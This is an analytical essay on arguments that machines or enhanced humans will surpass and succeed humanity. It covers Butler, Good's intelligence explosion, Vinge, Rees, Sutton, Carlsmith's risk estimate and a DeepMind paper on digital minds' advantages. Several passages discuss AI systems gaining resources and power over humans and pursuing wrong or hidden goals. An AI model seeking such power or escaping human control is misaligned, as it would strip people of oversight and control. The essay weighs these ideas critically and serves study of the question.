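# Human cognitive limits and the case that AI or enhanced humans will surpass human intelligence

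## The argument in outline

Human cognitive limits are the bounds that the body sets on human thought. A brain has to fit inside a skull, its signals travel much more slowly than electronic ones, and what it has learned is lost when the person dies. Many scientists and philosophers conclude from facts like these that humans will not always be the most capable minds on Earth. Some expect machines to take that place, and others expect biologically altered people to. A third group thinks the bodily limits matter little, because writing, instruments, institutions and computers already let people think far beyond what the brain could manage alone.

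The three limits that come up most often are learning, lifespan and travel. People take years to master a field, and nobody can copy what they have learned into another person's head. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), complained that too much of what a mind has worked to gain dies with it. The physicist J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), imagined medicine producing a perfect man who lives for about 120 years, but thought he would still find his mortality a burden, with so much left to experience and understand. An even longer life might not be enough either. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), expected a mind of fixed capacity to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. Human bodies also limit travel, because they need oxygen and food wherever they go, and Bernal thought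 space would suit mechanized people better than organic ones.

The argument considers two possible successors to present-day humans. An artificial successor would be a machine intelligence that comes to exceed humans in most cognitive work. An enhanced human would be a person whose cognitive ability has been raised by genetic selection, gene editing, drugs or implants. The boundary between them is not sharp. Bernal proposed a living human brain in a rigid cylinder, supplied by an artificial heart and lungs and connected by nerves to whatever eyes and limbs its work required. He also imagined synthetic parts taking over from the brain cells.

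Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as able as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence far exceeds even the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster meets neither definition, since it does only one thing. The mathematician I. J. Good used the higher standard early, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which describes a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

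Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could be superhuman. A mind equivalent to a human one but running much faster would have what he called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would require a better kind of mind, and he doubted that speed could produce one, just as a dog might think for a thousand years without reaching a single human insight. An AGI on fast enough hardware would be weakly superhuman from its first day, but it would not necessarily understand things that no human can.

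### The five premises

The case for expecting a successor runs as follows.

1. Biology bounds human thought.
2. Humans can move those bounds only slightly while they stay as they are.
3. Artificial or re-engineered minds need not share those bounds.
4. Someone will build such minds.
5. The most capable minds tend to gain control.

Therefore humans are unlikely to remain the dominant intelligence, where dominance means having the greatest control over what happens on Earth and beyond it.

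Hardly anyone disputes that biology limits thought in some way. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists limits on the number of cells, energy supply, signal speed, memory, and the rate at which information gets in and out. He adds that human cognition depends centrally on the brain even when people work in groups and with technology. This second claim matters more because sceptics will contest it. A computer leaves a physicist's brain unchanged, but the brain may no longer be what limits the physicist's work.

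Bernal considered this objection in 1929. Someone might argue, he wrote, that responsive machinery outside an unaltered body could give people all the control they need. He answered that human physiology and psychology must become the limiting factor "sooner or later", but gave no argument that they must. He said more about why breeding would not be enough. He thought eugenics and good health might bring out the full potential of the species but would leave the species itself unaltered. Changing the germ line would be slow and eventually limited by what flesh and blood can do.

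The claim that other minds need not share these bounds is modest. Carlsmith says only that some or all of the constraints do not apply to some possible brains and artificial systems. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an online essay, treats the human level as an accident of evolution, which had to work with slow neurons and with skulls small enough to pass through a primate's birth canal. That is a good reason to think intelligence can exceed the human level, but a much weaker reason to think it can do so by a large margin or cheaply, since a mind not confined to a skull still needs energy and hardware.

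The possibility of greater intelligence does not guarantee that anyone will build it. Vinge argued that competition would drive its development, because automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a country that outlaws it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Carlsmith is more careful and allows that catastrophe, deliberate choice or some other disruption of science could prevent this development. Vinge did think hardware progress might level off before any machine "woke up" if single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted an estimate that computer hardware would equal the brain's in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that neurons were that powerful, which could leave the machines of the day short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

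A chain of premises also loses strength at every link. Carlsmith's paper contains a six-premise argument for a narrower and darker conclusion, that AI systems with the wrong objectives will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about 5 percent overall, which he raised to more than 10 percent in May 2022. The same arithmetic applies to the five premises above. If *p*₁ is the probability of the opening premise and each later *p* is the probability of a premise given all those before it, the chance that the whole chain holds is

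*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

Someone who is 90 percent sure of each step should be about 59 percent sure of the whole chain, and someone who is 80 percent sure of each step should be about 33 percent sure of it. These figures are closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate for the conclusion, because humans could lose their position in a way the premises do not describe.

### Four meanings of "eclipse"

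Surpassing human intelligence means exceeding humans in cognitive ability, but people who predict it may mean that AI or enhanced humans will do better at tasks, understand more, hold more power, or replace humans altogether. Much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings, even though doing better at tasks does not entail any of the other three.

Arithmetic shows that a machine can outperform humans at a task without understanding it better. *Plenty of Room Above Us* correctly cites arithmetic as a case where machines far surpass humans, but nobody thinks a pocket calculator understands numbers better than the child holding it.

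The usual analogy for the claim that greater intelligence brings power is with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, supposedly because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith calls the analogy suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. He thinks it matters more that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will have a good deal of say over the minds they build.

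The claim that humans will be replaced, as well as surpassed, is a further step. People outdo horses and dogs at nearly every cognitive task and decide how these animals live, yet both remain plentiful. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), the English writer Samuel Butler expected machines to keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs. He thought humans would lose their supremacy but go on living, probably in more comfort than before.

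The first four premises support only a conclusion about ability. The step to dominance depends entirely on the claim that the most capable minds tend to gain control. The conclusion that humans would go extinct would need a further reason, such as a conflict over resources or a successor with no use for humans.

### Early history

The idea is older than the electronic computer. Butler set it out in a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. The letter appeared less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler's contribution was to treat machines as a new kingdom of life that develops far faster than animals and plants, so that people are making their own successors. He also noted that machines were held back because they could not reproduce without human help, and that until they could, people and machines would need each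 other. The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, though this is hard to take entirely seriously.

Bernal added enhanced humans to the argument. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end," he wrote. He thought humanity might split in two, with a class of scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the population, altering themselves and moving into space. The rest might keep the Earth as a "human zoo", managed so well that they never noticed they were living in one. He gave this scheme or something like it "about an even chance".

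With the arrival of computers, the argument returned to machines. In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and to take control at some stage (reproduced in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good (1962) then proposed an early version of a mechanism. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one at the level of a human baby, then one at the level of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it about its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. By 1965, Good had reduced this to a short deduction. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses humans at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it can design better machines than humans can, and those can design better ones still. Good called the result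 an "intelligence explosion". The deduction shows that improvement could continue without human designers, but not that it would be fast, since speed also depends on how much harder each new design is than the one before.

Moravec described the succession as an inheritance and called the machines humanity's "artificial progeny". He argued that humans already store much of their knowledge outside their genes, in libraries and computers, and that once machines can maintain and improve themselves, culture can go on evolving without human biology.

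Vinge's contribution was to argue that superhuman intelligence could come from more than one technology. He named four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Any of these would bring what he called the Singularity, a point beyond which existing models of the future no longer work. He also thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building AI from scratch, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

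The predicted dates have held up less well than the ideas. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. Moravec repeatedly revised his predictions. In his 1998 preface, he recalls first predicting that multimillion-dollar computers would reach human competence within twenty years, then predicting in *Mind Children* that ten-thousand-dollar personal computers would reach humanlike performance in forty years, or about 2028. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his prediction could still prove right. Missed dates do little to weaken the five premises, because none of them includes a date. This is also a weakness, because predictions without deadlines are very hard to prove wrong.

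### Three positions

People who expect artificial successors accept all five premises and think the minds that surpass ours will be machines. The astronomer Martin Rees takes this view in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), as does the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2025), though Sutton also leaves room for augmented humans.

Those who expect enhanced humans can accept the same premises. They agree that people will not get far as they are, and propose changing them, so that the re-engineered minds are descendants or later versions of present humans. The conclusion is harder for them because it depends on whether an enhanced person is still human. If so, humans keep their place by changing, which is the outcome Vinge named when he asked what the best possible Singularity would look like. If enhanced people are a new kind of being, humans have lost their place to them,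 as they would have to machines.

Defenders of tools and culture reject the premise that unaltered humans can extend their cognitive limits only slightly. They grant that the brain is small and slow, but argue that people have been extending its reach for thousands of years without altering it. Many also reject the premise that the most capable minds tend to gain control, at least for artificial minds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) class AI with electricity and the internet and object to treating it as a separate species. Vinge, by contrast, had written that any machine that fitted Good's definition would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are the tools of rabbits.

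## Why artificial minds might take the lead

Rees writes that organic brains have chemical and metabolic limits on their size and processing power, and that humans may already be close to them. Silicon computers do not have these limits, and he thinks they could develop as dramatically as life did between single cells and people. He adds that even cautious forecasters expect machines to overtake humans within centuries, and that the Earth has billions of years ahead of it. On that timescale, he sees the tens of thousands of years in which biological brains have done abstract thinking as a brief prelude to a machine culture.

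Rees makes a claim about the direction of AI but gives no date. He thinks people who disagree about AI mostly disagree about "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel". A delay hardly matters to his argument, since even a thousand years is only a millionth of a billion years.

His statement that "no such limits" constrain computers should be read narrowly, because computers also use energy and their signals cannot travel faster than light. The contrast between computers and brains holds only if the limits on computers are much higher.

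The long future also does less for the argument than it seems to. Suppose that each year there is a small, constant chance *p* that people build machines that surpass them. Suppose there is also a small, constant chance *q* that they permanently lose the ability or the will to do so, through a catastrophe or a lasting ban. Given unlimited time, the chance that the machines come first is roughly

*p* / (*p* + *q*).

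If *p* is 1 percent and *q* is 0.1 percent, this is about 91 percent. If the two are equal, it is 50 percent, however many billions of years remain. Rees therefore needs *q* to be much smaller than *p*, but he gives no reason in his essay to think it is.

### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In an interview in September 2025 he gave an argument in four steps:

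1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to digital intelligence "or augmented humans" is inevitable. A world run by people with brain implants would confirm his prediction as well as a world run by machines, so the four steps give no reason to think either outcome is more likely.

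Sutton does not discuss the limits of biology here, and he assumes that intelligence can exceed the human level. The first step seems meant to explain why nobody will stop AI development, since a worldwide ban would need a worldwide authority, though he does not say so. The first and last steps are claims about politics and power, and are the easiest to dispute.

The argument does not depend on the success of today's chatbots. Sutton thinks large language models, which learn to continue human text, start in the wrong place, because they have no goal in the world and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. What he expects to make the difference is design. People can already produce new intelligent beings by having children, but they do so without understanding how intelligence works. Engineers who did understand it could change it deliberately, and much faster. (That understanding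 would presumably also help anyone who wanted to redesign a human brain.)

Sutton calls his steps "clear and sure to happen", but he doesn't show that they are. He gives no mechanism for the third step, which would explain why a machine that reached the human level would go past it.

### Six advantages of digital intelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the most detailed answer. It examines what might follow a machine with the ability of a typical person, and it sets an unusually high standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

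To describe a scale that continues past humans, they borrow a measure from two of the paper's authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It scores an agent π by its average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on simple tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

The sum runs over all task environments μ. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Human ability is one point on this scale. A theoretical agent called AIXI is at the top, but no computer can run it exactly. Real programs can approximate it, but with the brute-force versions, steady gains in intelligence require very rapid growth in computing power. The measure shows that the scale extends above human ability, but not how much computing power it would take to get there.

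The advantages arise because people know the complete program of an AI system but have no comparable description of a brain. Genewein and colleagues list six consequences.

Machines can take in and produce information faster than people. A language model can take in several books in seconds, while a person who reads 250 words a minute needs six hours for one book of 90,000 words. With suitable sensors and motors, machines would also sense and act on the physical world faster than people.

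Internal processing can also speed up. More computing power lets a system run one chain of reasoning faster or run many at once, for example by trying a thousand routes to a proof in parallel. The authors count this as a major advantage even with diminishing returns. They say that today's models plateau fairly quickly when given more computing power to answer a question.

Artificial minds could also have larger memories. A lawyer has to keep rereading a long case file, whereas a machine could hold the whole file in working memory while it drafts an argument. Models have already memorised large parts of the internet, although they still have trouble with very long inputs.

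The fourth advantage is substrate independence, which means that a program can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while running. A person has to keep the same brain, but an AI system that runs on this year's chips could move to faster or more economical ones next year, or spread its parts across several machines.

An AI system can be copied exactly, including what it has learned. If one system spent a year learning how a hospital works, its owner could start a hundred more with the same experience, pause them when demand fell, and restore a backup after a failure. But each new doctor has to learn medicine from the beginning, and what a doctor knows dies with her. This is roughly what Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, means by "mortal computation."

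Finally, machines can share experience while they are still learning. A thousand copies of one robot could each practise on a different kind of door. Training calculates small corrections to the numbers in each copy's network, and engineers can average these corrections and apply the result to every copy. Sharing recordings is less reliable, because a recording shows what another agent did but may not give enough information to learn how to make the decision oneself.

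Sutton thinks this kind of sharing is dangerous because a system that sends out a copy to study a new subject, then merges what the copy learned back into itself, may also import viruses or hidden goals. He thinks a mind could destroy itself this way, and that protecting against it will become a major problem. The advantage may therefore be smaller in practice than you would expect from the speed of the connection.

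In an earlier survey, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala covers a broader range of advantages, including the ability to redesign one's own algorithms and motives. He also counts human biases and socially motivated thinking as handicaps that a digital mind might escape. Genewein and colleagues list only advantages that grow with computing power, so nearly all of them concern speed, capacity or numbers, and would produce what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Memory might be the exception, since a mind that can hold many more ideas at once may see connections that a smaller one would miss.

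### How the advantages grow

Faster computers help people collect and process more data. AI systems benefit far more, according to Genewein and colleagues, because they can use the extra computing power for their own thinking. The gap between AI and people should therefore widen as hardware improves.

Their estimate of the growth rate combines three trends. Each year, computing power per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware grows by about 2.5, and better algorithms do the same work with about a third of the computing power. Multiplied together,

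1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by ten billion. For every AI system that can run today, there could be more copies than there are people. If spending stopped growing altogether, hardware and algorithms would still cut costs about fourfold a year, and a job that uses $1 billion of computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

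These are extrapolations, and computing power is not the same as ability. If ability rises with the logarithm of computing power, each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of ability, so the ten-billion-fold increase yields ten equal steps. If ability rises in proportion to computing power, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can give a definite answer about which to expect, or whether the truth lies in between.

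Google DeepMind researchers think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of systems count. 一色 (2026), in *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」 超知能に至る4つの経路と6つのボトルネック*, describes a thought experiment from the June version of their paper in which individual models stop improving once they match a typical person, and only 1,000 can run at first. If that number grew tenfold each year, 100 million could run five years later. It is hard to believe that together they would achieve no more than one person.

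It is less clear whether they would outperform the best human organisations. Human groups gain a great deal from members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how far copies of one model can do the same. The lead author returned to the subject in November with *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), which presents the development of AI beyond the human level as a matter for empirical research as well as philosophy. According to a summary of the essay in Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență*, even a huge increase in the number and speed of AI agents would not by itself guarantee superintelligence.

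### Disadvantages and limits

Digital minds have some disadvantages too. Analog computation, which works with continuous physical quantities, could in principle use less energy. Digital systems also have to convert signals whenever they sense the physical world or act on it.

A more surprising disadvantage is fast input and output, which Genewein and colleagues put at the top of their own list. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that humans benefit from communicating slowly. Because they can think far more than they can say or hear, they have to form compact models of the world and of one another. A machine that can exchange information almost without restriction may never need such abstractions, and so may not learn to form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human abstractions, but say they do not know whether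 this is enough.

Alexander Lerchner, another co-author of the paper, suspects that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. According to the paper, a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton, would be highly unlikely to reach general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on. That may be right, but no scientist of 1650 could have done it either. Humanity needed more than two and a half centuries of shared work and experiment, so a fair comparison would give the machines time and laboratories too.

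The paper also lists limits that apply to every possible mind. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, measurements are never perfectly precise, and some mathematical questions have no general method of solution. Most of these limits do little to keep AI from surpassing humans. Chess programs, for example, beat every grandmaster even though perfect play would require a search too large for even very advanced computers.

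Real time is a more practical constraint. Living things grow at their own pace, and nobody can simulate them or the weather well enough to replace every experiment. Suppose that thinking takes up 80 percent of a research project and waiting for experiments takes up the other 20 percent. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster would shorten the whole project by a factor of only

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/1000) ≈ 5,

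and no further increase in thinking speed would push the factor above 5. A better researcher might need fewer experiments because it chose better hypotheses, and Genewein and colleagues expect AI to help in this way. That would be an improvement in judgement, however, which speed alone does not provide.

### The brain as one organ among many

Carlsmith makes a more cautious case. He calls the human brain an "extremely specific and limited organ" and thinks it very likely that other possible cognitive systems could learn, communicate and reason much better. His evidence includes the variation in ability between people and between species, and the tasks at which machines already match or exceed humans. His argument does not depend on a forecast of computing power or a theory of what form the better mind would take.

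Carlsmith also says that human abilities are nowhere near any hard limit, whereas Rees suspects that organic brains are close to theirs. They can both be right if brains are near the limit of what biological tissue allows and other materials allow much more.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) similarly place biological minds in "a small corner of a much larger space of possible minds" in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. Whether artificial minds could take the lead depends on whether some minds in that space are much better than ours and whether engineers can find them. The size of the space proves little, since most of the minds in it could be worse than ours, just as most ways of assembling aircraft parts produce something that cannot fly.

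### From a possible mind to an actual one

A better mind might be possible and still never be built. A city on the seabed, for example, is physically possible, but it would be very expensive and few people want to live there. Carlsmith therefore uses one premise that powerful AI systems will become possible and affordable, and another that people will have strong incentives to build them.

The usual reply is that AI differs from the seabed city because every partial success is useful and funds the next attempt. Like Vinge, Genewein and colleagues point to rivalry between countries, which they suspect could override a deliberate slowdown prompted by accidents or a public backlash. The rivalry makes construction likely as long as it continues, so this argument relies on the same lack of agreement as Sutton's first step.

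Incentives cannot guarantee a discovery, though. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI around 2030 but thinks it may take "one or two more big breakthroughs", as quoted in *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. His candidates include better memory and the ability to keep learning after training. Ideas may also become harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They answer that tenfold annual growth in computing power would supply 18 times as many AI researchers in little more than a year, but only once AI systems are good enough to do the research.

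The six advantages likewise multiply whatever ability a system already has. An ordinary spreadsheet has most of them, since it reads data quickly, forgets nothing, runs on almost any computer and copies perfectly, but it is not intelligent. The advantages are therefore much better evidence of what would happen after a machine reached the human level than of whether one will get there. 一色 reports that the June paper expected, with low confidence, either a stall short of AGI or a fairly smooth transition from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. Stopping exactly at the human level would require several obstacles to be insurmountable at once.

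The list also doesn't show how large a machine's lead would be. Its entries have no common unit, and nobody knows how much better a mind becomes when its memory doubles or it gains a thousand copies. Sotala found that how quickly a digital mind could exploit its advantages depends heavily on how hardware improves and how easy minds are to modify. Someone could accept all six advantages and still expect the lead to be modest for a long time, particularly in work limited by the speed of physical processes.

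## Why enhanced humans might be the successors

The main technical reason to expect the next leading minds to descend from humans is that the human brain is already a working general intelligence, so people could improve it without first discovering how to build a mind from nothing. People also differ widely in ability, partly for genetic reasons, which suggests that the brain has room for improvement. Enhanced people would presumably also inherit human motives and grow up among human families and friends, which cannot be guaranteed for a machine.

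### Building on the brain

Vinge called enhancing human intelligence "intelligence amplification" and thought it would be easier than building AI from scratch. He did not want to cut AI research, and he expected each field to help the other.

Vernor Vinge's term "intelligence amplification" covers much more than altered bodies. He counted every improvement in finding or sharing information as a small gain in intelligence, and he thought a person with a PhD and a good 1993 workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. His proposed projects included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and software that would make a committee more effective than its members. These examples support the case for tools and culture at least as much as the case for changing the brain.

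Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on amplification and writes as tsvibt, surveys more direct methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. His target, which he calls "strong" amplification, is to produce many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He labels the numbers in his table comparing the methods as made up.

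His case for working with biology is that researchers can copy nature's work by studying the billions of brains that already exist, instead of figuring out for themselves what makes a brain clever. They compare many people's genomes with their test results to find which genetic variants tend to go with higher scores. Adding up the variants' small effects gives a polygenic score. Researchers don't need to know what each variant does in the brain, just as a farmer can breed cows that give more milk without understanding how an udder works.

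tsvibt claims that genetic variation explains more than seven of every ten IQ points. This is a high figure, and the wording can mislead. Heritability describes differences between people in a particular population, so it does not mean that seventy of someone's hundred points come from their genes. The same genes might also account for less of the variation in a country where some children go hungry and others do not. Still, the argument needs only a substantial genetic contribution. If helpful variants are scattered across the population, a child could in principle carry more of them than anyone has so far.

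One objection to enhancing human intelligence is "Algernon's law", discussed in tsvibt's survey, which holds that if evolution could have made a change to the brain but didn't, the change probably brings no reproductive advantage or has some drawback. Some drawbacks matter less now than they once did. A brain that burns more energy was a serious burden when food was scarce, but it hardly matters to people with plenty to eat. Parents may also value intelligence for reasons unrelated to how many grandchildren they get. One reader of the survey adds that evolution takes time and may not have finished. These replies make improvement plausible, but they do not show which drawbacks a particular variant has, and modern life may not have removed all of them.

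Of the methods in the survey, tsvibt is most hopeful about germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants linked to higher IQ. In *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification*, a list of projects he would like the Survival and Flourishing Fund to support, he says it would also reduce the risk of disease. However, it would not help people already alive, and the child cannot consent.

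He is much more wary of whole-brain emulation, which would run a detailed copy of a brain as software. The other methods start with a normal brain as "the basic engine" and modify it, but an emulation has to recreate the brain first. According to the survey, scientists partly understand what a neuron does in less than a second, but know little about the slower processes that thinking also depends on. An emulation that left those out might be unable to think like a brain, even if it looked like one.

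### Secular intelligent design

Rees expects machines to take the lead eventually, but he thinks enhanced humans will play an important part in the transition. In his 2024 speech *The Future of Spaceflight*, he argues that robots are making astronauts unnecessary for science, so the people who settle Mars will mostly be privately funded adventurers. He expects them to be badly suited to Mars and so to have a strong reason to redesign themselves and their children with genetic and cyborg technology. He hopes governments will regulate these technologies heavily on Earth, but he thinks Martian settlers will be beyond the regulators' reach.

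Rees calls this process "secular intelligent design", after the religious doctrine that a designer made living things. Because people would design the changes themselves instead of waiting for natural selection, he thinks the settlers could become a new species within a few centuries.

The weak point in Rees's argument is that Mars gives people a reason to change their bodies, but not necessarily to become more intelligent. Settlers need protection from radiation and low gravity, which stronger bones would help provide. A small colony where everyone has to master several trades might value intelligence more, but Rees does not argue this. Regulation might also reach further than he supposes, since a colony that imports its medicines and machine parts has to stay on good terms with its suppliers. If Vinge is right that competition defeats any ban, enhancement could happen on Earth before anyone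 settles Mars.

In *Curtains For Us All?*, Rees (2017) allows that something genetically engineered from us might surpass us, but he thinks an electronic intelligence is more likely to. He also imagines settlers linking themselves to machines or downloading themselves into them. In an interview quoted in Mind Matters' *Noted Astronomer Envisions Cyborgs on Mars*, he calls the balance between organic and electronic intelligence "the key question". He suspects that organic brains are near their limits, so settlers who wanted to keep improving would eventually have to stop being biological. Enhanced humans would then be the most intelligent beings only briefly, before their electronic descendants surpassed them.

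### Merging with machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Elon Musk hope people can avoid falling behind machines by connecting their brains to computers. Kurzweil expects these computers to do a growing share of each person's thinking, until most of it is no longer biological. Musk helped found Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and has argued that a much faster connection between brains and computers would help people keep up with AI.

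Vinge had already written that simply inserting a large grid of electrodes into an adult brain "certainly won't do it", because the brain has no circuits for using such a fast connection. He suggested installing the grid in an embryo, so that the brain could organise itself around the connection as it grew. He proposed trying this on animals first and did not expect quick results.

Even a good connection between a brain and a computer might leave the brain with little to do. The person's share of the work would limit the speed of the whole, just as waiting for experiments slows a research project. A machine that does every step itself avoids that limit. In a chess team where the program is far stronger than the player, the player can only approve its moves or replace them with worse ones. Anyone competing against such a team has an incentive to use the program alone.

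Vinge cites a possible precedent for something new developing from within something old: the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. But if it did, organic life later survived without the crystals.

One possible answer is that the person in a merged system might still make the important decisions, despite being slower than the computer. A patient can take a week to decide whether to have an operation that a surgeon performs in an hour, and the decision is still the patient's. The person could likewise choose the system's goals and leave the rest to the computer. This would preserve human control if the arrangement held, but it would not make the person much more intelligent, because the computer would do most of the thinking.

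Another answer is to improve the brain itself. tsvibt doubts that computer implants would greatly increase creative problem-solving, because programmers do not know how to write code that turns one pattern of brain activity into another useful one. Neurons can organise themselves when they are connected to other neurons, so he prefers to link brain areas that are not normally connected directly, to link two people's brains, or to connect a brain to tissue grown in a laboratory. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, takes up about half the volume of a human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's. He thinks this suggests that fast communication between distant areas is important for thinking, and artificial wiring might provide more of it.

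Some readers of tsvibt's survey think he underrates computers. One argues that a person who could instantly recall any fact and solve any calculation would surely be smarter. Another distinguishes plug-ins, such as memory and arithmetic, which should be fairly easy to add, from core abilities, such as critical thinking and speed of understanding, which would be much harder to improve. That distinction seems right. Plug-ins could make a person far more capable, but a machine can use them just as well without the person. Humans would have a lasting role in a merger only if the core improves too, or if the brain contributes something that machines cannot supply more cheaply.

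### Enhancement before superintelligence

Some AI safety researchers want enhanced humans to come before superintelligent AI because they think present-day humans cannot make such AI safe. They worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. According to tsvibt's reading in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sees amplifying human intelligence as perhaps the main way to avoid the danger, if people can delay AGI for some time. Much smarter people would then solve alignment before anyone built AGI.

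Many AI researchers would rather have AI do this work. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that people would have no reliable way to check its proposals. But ordinary people might be equally unable to check proposals from enhanced researchers. They would have to trust the researchers' motives, so the plan to use enhanced humans depends heavily on those humans keeping human values.

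*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from the same website, argues that rapid progress by human scientists would weaken the case for rushing to superhuman AI. If people were already curing diseases quickly, there would be less reason to gamble on a machine that might cure them faster. tsvibt agrees and adds that developers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who plainly understood the technology better than they did.

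tsvibt also uses a version of the reversal test, which Bostrom helped devise to expose a bias towards leaving things as they are. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest one. He concludes that raising intelligence would probably reduce the risk, though he admits this is not a proof. His first claim is open to doubt, because people who were not clever enough to build an AGI could not destroy themselves with one, although they might be worse at surviving other dangers.

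Many of the enhanced people could go into AI and speed it up. tsvibt accepts this possibility but thinks extra intelligence would help safety more, because developers can try repeatedly to build a powerful system and learn from each failure, while those making it safe may get only one attempt and so need more theory and foresight. He also says that if a society steers its brightest people into dangerous work, solving that problem itself takes more brainpower. That may be true eventually, but it doesn't help if the enhanced people go into building AI before they have fixed the society, and enhanced children would have to grow up before they could do either.

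### Human values and unequal access

Enhanced people would start out easier to trust than machines in some ways. They would have human emotions and childhoods, and many would love people who had not been enhanced. Vinge hoped that, in the best case, their knowledge of their roots would temper whatever injustice occurred. tsvibt warns that brain emulations would be more likely than other enhanced minds to acquire distorted or alien values. Editing a few genes leaves in place the structures beneath the cortex, which play a large role in what people value. An emulation would have to model those structures, and he thinks they would be harder to model accurately than the cortex because they vary more in form.

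But humans are not necessarily good. In his interview with Sutton, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that people would hardly want to hand power to a future generation of them. Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than AI, but he did not. He wrote that evolution has left people with a habit of treating competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one that grew out of "fang and talon". One reader of tsvibt's survey also notes that keeping a mind's preferences stable as its intelligence grows is a problem for humans as well as for AI.

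tsvibt replies that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks, and that even values depend on understanding. This is partly right. A more intelligent minister might foresee that a policy would cause a famine, but foreseeing the famine is not the same as caring about its victims. A better defence is comparative: enhanced people need only be more trustworthy than machines whose motives nobody understands. Societies have long experience of restraining selfish and ambitious people, although nearly all of it comes from dealing with people who were not vastly more intelligent than those restraining them.

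Sutton questions whether kinship should count for so much. He says most people already have little influence over who controls governments or nuclear weapons, and he is open to change because humanity's record is poor. He thinks people can choose to regard AI systems as their offspring. Patel compares AI to children, whose parents try to give them good values without planning their whole lives. Sutton finds this reasonable and adds that change should be voluntary. If a good upbringing matters more than biological descent, enhanced humans lose part of their advantage, though people have far more experience raising children than training machines.

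Unequal access to enhancement would make shared values harder to preserve. One of Vinge's reviewers told him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". A reader of tsvibt's survey fears that only a small fraction of the world would get these techniques, widening the gap between rich and poor. tsvibt answers that widely available enhancement would instead strengthen the majority's ability to restrain people who do harm, but accepts that a minority with exclusive access might escape regulation or drift away from everyone else's moral standards.

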